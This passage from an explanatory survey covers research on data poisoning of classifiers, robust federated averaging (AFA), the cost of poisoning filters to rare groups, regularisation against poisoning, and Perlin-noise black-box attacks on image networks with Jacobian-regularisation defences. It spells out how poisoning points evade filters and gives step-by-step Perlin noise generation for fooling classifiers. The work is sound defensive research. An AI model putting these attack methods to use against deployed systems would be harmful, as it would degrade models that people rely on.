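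Poison that passes the filter is not necessarily very harmful. An attacker who controlled 40% of the data raised the error by only about ten percentage points, and the effect of 20% poison shrank as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images. Causing one specific error took much less poison. In a ten-digit classifier trained on 10,000 images, 4% poison raised the share of 3s misread as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rose only slightly.

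Koh and colleagues did far more general damage with less poison. They added 3% poison and tested five filters, each of which discarded the most unusual 5% of every class. A linear classifier's error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. The earlier attacks they tried all failed against the filters, which agrees with the Imperial result. Their own attacks succeeded because they treated the filters' rules as constraints from the start and placed poisoning points close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal. The attacker also knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure.

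The damage varied widely between datasets. One of these attacks raised the error on Enron above 20% but had no appreciable effect on MNIST 1s and 7s. The Enron data have more features than training emails, so an attacker has many more directions in which to move a point without making it conspicuous. Results on MNIST, the group's usual test, are therefore weak evidence about text.

Koh and colleagues fitted their nearest-neighbour filter on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, where poisoning points count as one another's neighbours. They did not break the Imperial outlier filter, which measures distances only to trusted examples, so placing poisoning points close together does not help the attacker. They draw this distinction themselves, but leave open whether a small trusted set can stop an attacker without also rejecting honest data that differ from it. The label-correction rule lacks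 this protection because it takes its neighbours from the untrusted data. Koh and colleagues did not test this rule, but Paudice and colleagues had already listed poisoning points that work together as a problem for future research.

### Filtering updates in federated learning

In federated learning, participants keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. The server cannot inspect the training examples, so it has to filter the updates. Under the standard method, Federated Averaging, the server sends out the current model and each participant trains it further on local data. The server then averages the returned parameters, giving more weight to participants with more data. A single participant who sends extreme values can ruin the average.

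Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, propose a replacement called Adaptive Federated Averaging (AFA). In each round the server does the following:

1. Average the updates, weighting each participant by its amount of data and its estimated reliability.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between each update and the average, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.
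3. Compare the mean and the median of these similarities. If the mean is lower, discard updates whose similarity is more than two standard deviations below the median. Otherwise, discard those more than two standard deviations above it.
4. Recompute the average and repeat until there is nothing left to discard, widening the limit by half a standard deviation each time to spare honest participants.

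The method discards updates that are too similar to the average because very large updates pull the average towards themselves and then match it almost perfectly, while updates from honest participants do not. It assumes that more than half of the participants are honest, which keeps the median similarity within the range of the honest participants' updates.

The server also keeps a record of each participant. After $g$ good updates and $b$ bad ones, the estimated reliability in the experiments is

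$$
p = \frac{3+g}{6+g+b}
$$

A new participant's score starts at 0.5 and falls to 3/11, or about 0.27, after five bad rounds in a row. The server uses the same counts to calculate the probability that the participant sends good updates no more than half the time. Once that probability passes roughly 95%, the server blocks the participant for the rest of training. In most of the tests, participants who sent random noise were blocked after five rounds.

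The researchers compared AFA with plain averaging and two established defences. One, Multi-KRUM, keeps the updates that most resemble one another. The other, the coordinate-wise median, takes the median of each parameter separately. The tests had 10 or 100 participants, 30% of them bad. The bad participants sent random parameters, trained on noisy inputs or set all their training labels to zero. The table gives the test error with ten participants under the last attack, a form of label flipping.

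| Dataset | Plain averaging | Multi-KRUM | Coordinate-wise median | AFA | AFA without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.5% | 79.0% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 24.5% | 34.8% | 24.0% | 15.5% | 14.7% |
| Spambase | 14.1% | 8.2% | 8.4% | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 58.3% | 44.0% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

AFA did significantly better than Multi-KRUM in 25 of the 32 combinations of dataset, attack and number of participants, and worse in one. It did better than the median in 20 and worse in two. The most striking figure in the table is due in large part to the small number of participants. With 100 participants, Multi-KRUM's error on MNIST under the same attack was 4.6%, compared with 4.0% for AFA.

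AFA was also faster than Multi-KRUM and the median. With 100 participants on MNIST, the server needed 0.35 seconds per round for AFA, 4.51 for Multi-KRUM and 3.68 for the median. Plain averaging took 0.03 seconds. Efficiency seems to matter to developers, since practical applications used only plain averaging, according to *Fake or Compromised?* (2024).

The server blocked every bad participant on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Spambase. On CIFAR-10 it missed most of the participants with noisy data, but their updates hardly affected the error. Deliberately inconspicuous updates are a greater worry, because a participant who stays within the limits passes each round's check and builds up a good record. Muñoz-González and colleagues say that AFA could be vulnerable to subtler attacks, including backdoors.

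The tests also made honest participants easy to recognize, because the researchers divided each dataset equally among them and their updates therefore resembled one another. Hospitals or phone users hold different kinds of data, so a hospital with unusual patients could send honest updates that differ from the rest in every round. AFA would then reduce the hospital's weight and might eventually block it.

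### The cost to under-represented groups

Filters for training examples carry the same risk, because a rare clean example can look much like poison. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured this risk for EPIc, a filter that repeatedly discards examples whose effect on training differs from that of the others. They used two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds, and few of the water birds appear against a land background. In CelebA, the model has to classify faces as blond or not blond, and blond men are rare.

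With 1–2% poison, EPIc removed most of the poisoning points, but it also removed examples from the rarest group at a similar rate. The researchers compared it with a version that could not remove under-represented examples. Accuracy on the worst-off group was 3.2 to 14.3 percentage points lower with ordinary EPIc. The largest difference was on CelebA, where that accuracy was 40.5% rather than 54.8%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 94%. The attack almost always failed against both versions, so removing the rare examples added almost no security.

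Giving rare groups more weight in training did not solve the problem. Methods that do this without group labels look for examples that are hard to learn, and poisoning points are hard to learn too. On CelebA, one such method raised a backdoor attack's success rate to 97.7%, compared with 0.3% when the researchers stopped the method from giving extra weight to poison.

The two 2018 studies report only average errors, which would hide a loss of this kind, and Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues did not test the Imperial filters. They did test the coordinate-wise median and other federated defences, with results consistent with those for EPIc. They also expect problems with defences that rely on a small clean reference set, because a typical sample contains few members of any rare group. The Imperial outlier filter uses trusted data in a similar way. A carefully balanced trusted set might avoid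 the problem, but they warn that collecting one could be difficult.

Label correction could do a different kind of harm by training the model on a mistake it was already likely to make. If a photograph of a water bird on land has mostly land birds as its nearest neighbours, the rule keeps the photograph and changes its label to "land bird".

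## Regularisation against poisoning and perturbed inputs

The group studied two related forms of regularisation. One penalises large weights to limit how much any example can change the model, so the learner can keep all its data instead of filtering it. The other makes a trained model less sensitive to small changes in its input, which helps against evasion.

### A penalty on large weights

The most common form, L2 regularisation, adds the squared size of the weights $w$ to the training loss:

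$$
\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}, w) + \frac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\,\lVert w \rVert_2^2
$$

The hyperparameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the exponential keeps it positive for any $\lambda$. A few poisoning points do the most damage when they can change the weights a lot. The penalty limits this by pulling the weights towards zero, more strongly the larger they are.

Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, and the clean data contribute $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ to the training loss, so the right weight is 1. A poisoning point contributes $\tfrac12(w+3)^2$. Without a penalty, training ends at −1, and the loss on clean data rises from 0 to 2. With $e^{\lambda} = 8$, training ends at −0.2 and the clean-data loss is 0.72. But if there is no attack, the same penalty shrinks the weight from 1 to 0.11 and raises the loss from 0 to 0.40. A strong penalty helps only when the data are poisoned, and whoever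 trains the model does not know whether they are.

Earlier research had suggested that regularisation gives little protection. In 2015 Xiao, Biggio and their co-authors attacked linear classifiers that used L2 regularisation, L1 regularisation (a penalty on the absolute size of the weights) or a mixture of the two, and found all of them very vulnerable. In *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) pointed out that this test can exaggerate the attacker's power because it kept $\lambda$ fixed however much poison was added. A learner who tunes $\lambda$ after the poison has arrived may choose a different value.

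### Choosing the strength under attack

In the new formulation, the learner has a small set of trusted clean examples and chooses hyperparameters that make the loss on them small. The attacker chooses poisoning points that make the same loss large:

$$
\min_{\Lambda}\;\max_{\mathcal{D}_p \in \Phi}\; L(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{val}}, \hat{w})
\quad \text{subject to} \quad
\hat{w} \in \arg\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{tr}} \cup \mathcal{D}_p,\, \Lambda,\, w)
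$$

Here $\Lambda$ stands for all the hyperparameters the learner tunes, such as a separate $\lambda$ for each layer of a neural network. The basic bilevel problem had only the attacker's maximisation in its outer part. The researchers call the general version multiobjective because the attacker and the learner may have objectives that depend on different examples, for example when the attacker wants errors on particular inputs. The formula above covers the worst case for overall accuracy, in which the attacker knows the trusted set and wants to raise the loss on all of it.

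A single backward pass through training serves both sides. It works as in the 2017 attack but also adds up the effect of $\lambda$. For L2 regularisation, the update at each training step of size $\eta$ is

$$
d\lambda \leftarrow d\lambda - \eta\, e^{\lambda}\, w^{\mathsf{T}} dw
$$

where $w$ holds the weights at that step and $dw$ is, as before, the sensitivity of the validation loss to the weights. The attacker then moves the points to raise that loss, while the learner moves $\lambda$ to lower it.

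Unlike the 2017 algorithm, this one saves the weights from every training step and optimises many poisoning points together. In the largest experiments, it optimised 350 points at a time, which for MNIST images meant adjusting 274,400 pixel values. For neural networks, the researchers drew new random starting weights before each update so that the points would not fit one particular network too closely.

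### Results with a learned penalty

The 2020 experiments used only 512 training examples, up to 85 of them poisoned (16.6%). In one test, a network with 266,433 parameters classified photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, as dogs or fish. The attack raised its error to as much as 12% when the penalty was very weak. With a learned penalty, the error rose moderately and levelled off once 10% of the data was poisoned.

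In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) ran larger tests, with 5,000 training images per task, and replaced up to 35% of those images with poisoned ones. The tasks were to tell 0s from 8s in MNIST, trousers from pullovers in Fashion-MNIST, and airplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10. The trusted set had 500 images for the first two tasks and 1,000 for the third. They attacked logistic regression and networks with two hidden layers, and built a separate attack against each setting of $\lambda$.

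Without regularisation, the error rose sharply. A fixed $\lambda$ tuned on clean data, as in the 2015 study, also left logistic regression highly vulnerable. A very large fixed $\lambda$ limited the damage but made the model less accurate when there was no attack, especially on CIFAR-10. The learned $\lambda$ largely avoided this trade-off. With it, logistic regression performed about as well on clean data as it did without regularisation, and its error under heavy poisoning was close to that with the very large $\lambda$.

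For logistic regression, the learned $\lambda$ rose with the share of poisoned data and then levelled off, so the penalty offset the poison only up to a point. In the workshop paper *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) conclude that organisations training on untrusted data should readjust their hyperparameters regularly.

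L1 regularisation, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, reduced the damage about as much as L2. But poisoning also made the classifiers give more weight to less relevant features, and a large L2 penalty limited this shift better than a large L1 penalty.

Regularisation helped the neural networks more than it helped logistic regression. The researchers attribute this to the networks' flexibility, which gives an attacker more ways to change the boundary between the classes. Giving each layer its own $\lambda$ barely changed the error. The learned penalties rose faster in the later layers than in the first, which suggests that poisoning changes the later layers most. Under heavy poisoning, the effect was more even across layers.

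### How far the protection extends

Learning the penalty requires trusted data. Ordinary cross-validation can't replace it, because it tests the model on held-out parts of the training data, which also contain poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues needed a trusted set only a tenth or a fifth the size of the training set, a more realistic ratio than in the group's study of outlier filters. But they did not compare the result with training on the trusted examples alone, and 500 clean images are probably enough to tell 0s from 8s quite accurately.

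The learned penalty gave a lower error with a smaller trusted set on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but with a larger one on CIFAR-10. The attacker in these tests could also see the trusted set, so a larger set helped both sides. A defender who kept the set secret would probably gain more from enlarging it.

A stronger attack than the one in these tests may exist. As in 2017, the gradient steps may have stopped at a local optimum, which the researchers think is why the learned $\lambda$ did slightly worse than the very large one under heavy poisoning. They also built the attacks in stages, fixing each batch of 350 points before optimising the next. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) shows by counterexample, in a much simpler setting, that adding the most harmful point at each stage can miss the most harmful combination.

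The tests covered only attacks on overall accuracy. The learner strengthens the penalty because poisoning raises the loss on trusted examples. A backdoor leaves that loss almost unchanged, so the method would probably not respond to it. Regularisation may also be difficult to combine with filters. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that in Koh, Steinhardt and Liang's experiments, stronger regularisation sometimes seemed to make outlier detectors less effective.

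Every task had just two classes, and the largest network in the 2023 study had fewer than 200,000 parameters, so the results are weak evidence about models with billions of parameters. In their 2026 paper on stealthy poisoning, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues again use gradients to update both the poisoning points and the hyperparameters, this time for regression.

### Noise that fools image classifiers

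Regularising the weights against poisoning does not address attacks made after training. One such attack uses a universal adversarial perturbation, a single fixed change that makes a model misclassify many different inputs. This is especially convenient for attackers because they can compute the perturbation once and reuse it. Earlier methods for finding these perturbations needed access to the model's parameters.

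Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, noticed that the perturbations looked like procedural noise, the textures that graphics software generates from a formula. They tested whether such noise would work as an attack in itself. Their main example, Perlin noise, comes from the film industry, where artists use it for natural-looking surfaces. The attack works as follows:

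1. Lay a grid over the image and give each grid corner a random direction.
2. Calculate a value for each pixel by smoothly blending the influence of the four nearest corners.
3. Add finer versions of the same pattern.
4. Pass the result through a sine function, which turns the smooth variation into distinct bands.
5. Limit the change to any pixel to 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and add the pattern to the image.

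Only four numbers control the pattern: two wavelengths, the number of finer versions and the frequency of the sine function. The researchers tried 1,000 random Perlin patterns on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the effect of one of the strongest on five networks.

| Network | Error on clean images | Error with the same Perlin pattern |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% |
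| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% |

A typical Perlin pattern raised Inception v3's error to about 58%, while random noise with the same limit on strength raised it to only 27%, so the difference comes from the pattern's structure. The paper's highest figure, 98.3%, is for an easier attack in which the attacker can try all 1,000 patterns on each image and needs only one to work.

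The attacker can also search for an effective pattern by querying the model, without access to its internals. A pattern tuned on 50 images fooled Inception v3 on 71.4% of the 5,000 test images. The noise also disrupted YOLO v3, which locates objects in images. Three-quarters of the Perlin patterns at least halved its average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, and YOLO v3 often failed to detect people.

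Co and colleagues suggest that the noise works because it contains many simple features, such as edges and stripes, that the early layers of these networks respond to. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) reports procedural patterns that outperform Perlin noise. Imperial College London reports that the group found networks trained to rely on shape rather than texture equally vulnerable, but to different patterns.

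The last row of the table shows the limits of adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data. The network in that row was trained on gradient-based attacks, but the noise still more than doubled its error. Co and colleagues argue that training against every type of attack would take too many resources, and that defenders should make models less sensitive to small input changes in general.

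### A penalty on sensitivity

Jacobian regularisation penalises that sensitivity directly. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is a matrix that describes how much each of the model's output scores changes when each input value changes slightly. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the scores change by about $J(x)\,\delta$, and the size of this change is at most the size of the Jacobian times the size of $\delta$. Training therefore minimises

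$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}} + \frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{JR}}}{2B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \lVert J(x_i) \rVert_F^2
$$

where $B$ is the number of images in a training batch and $\lVert J \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. Unlike adversarial training, the method does not need examples of attacks.

Other researchers had already used this penalty against perturbations tailored to individual images. Both *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) and *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) report that combining it with adversarial training improved robustness further.

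In *Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Co, Martínez-Rego and Lupu (2021) used Jacobian regularisation to defend against universal perturbations. They derived upper bounds on the effectiveness of these perturbations, based on the size of the Jacobian. In their experiments, regularisation made models up to four times as robust while maintaining performance on clean data. Imperial College London describes the early results as comparable to or better than adversarial training, with no loss of clean accuracy.

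In the group's next paper, *Jacobian Ensembles Improve Robustness Trade-offs to Adversarial Attacks*, Co, Martinez-Rego and colleagues (2022) found a less favourable trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean images. They combined the penalty with ensembles, which average the outputs of several models. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, and let perturbations change pixels by 10% to 25% of their range, more than the 6% limit in the Perlin tests. The table shows accuracy on clean images and average accuracy under attack.

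| Training method | MNIST: clean | MNIST: attacked | Fashion-MNIST: clean | Fashion-MNIST: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.1% | 31.9% | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Ensemble only | 98.1% | 42.8% | 91.2% | 12.7% |
| Jacobian penalty only | 98.4% | 74.2% | 79.0% | 31.2% |
| Both | 97.8% | 82.8% | 83.9% | 43.2% |

On MNIST, the penalty alone more than doubled accuracy under attack and reduced clean accuracy by less than one point. On Fashion-MNIST, the reduction was almost twelve points, or about seven with an ensemble added. The researchers conclude that a defender can have "the best of both worlds", which fits the MNIST results much better than the Fashion-MNIST ones. If all errors matter equally, the combined method beats standard training only when more than about 18% of inputs are under attack on Fashion-MNIST, or about 2.5% on MNIST.

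These rows show the settings with the best average of clean and attacked accuracy. A defender who expects few attacks would weight clean accuracy more heavily and might choose a weaker penalty. The comparison did not include adversarial training.

Co and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for ensembles. They treat the entries of each model's Jacobian as independent random numbers with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging $M$ models then reduces the expected square of each entry from $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$ to $\sigma^2/M + \mu^2$. This reduces sensitivities that differ between models but leaves those they share. Models trained on similar data probably share many sensitivities, which may explain why an ensemble without the penalty hardly helped on Fashion-MNIST.

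More recent theory supports the basic mechanism. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) shows that a training loss with a Jacobian penalty can be an upper bound on the loss under attack. The bound held on both training and test data in experiments with perturbations tailored to individual images. The penalty also narrowed the gap between a network's robustness on training images and its robustness on new ones.
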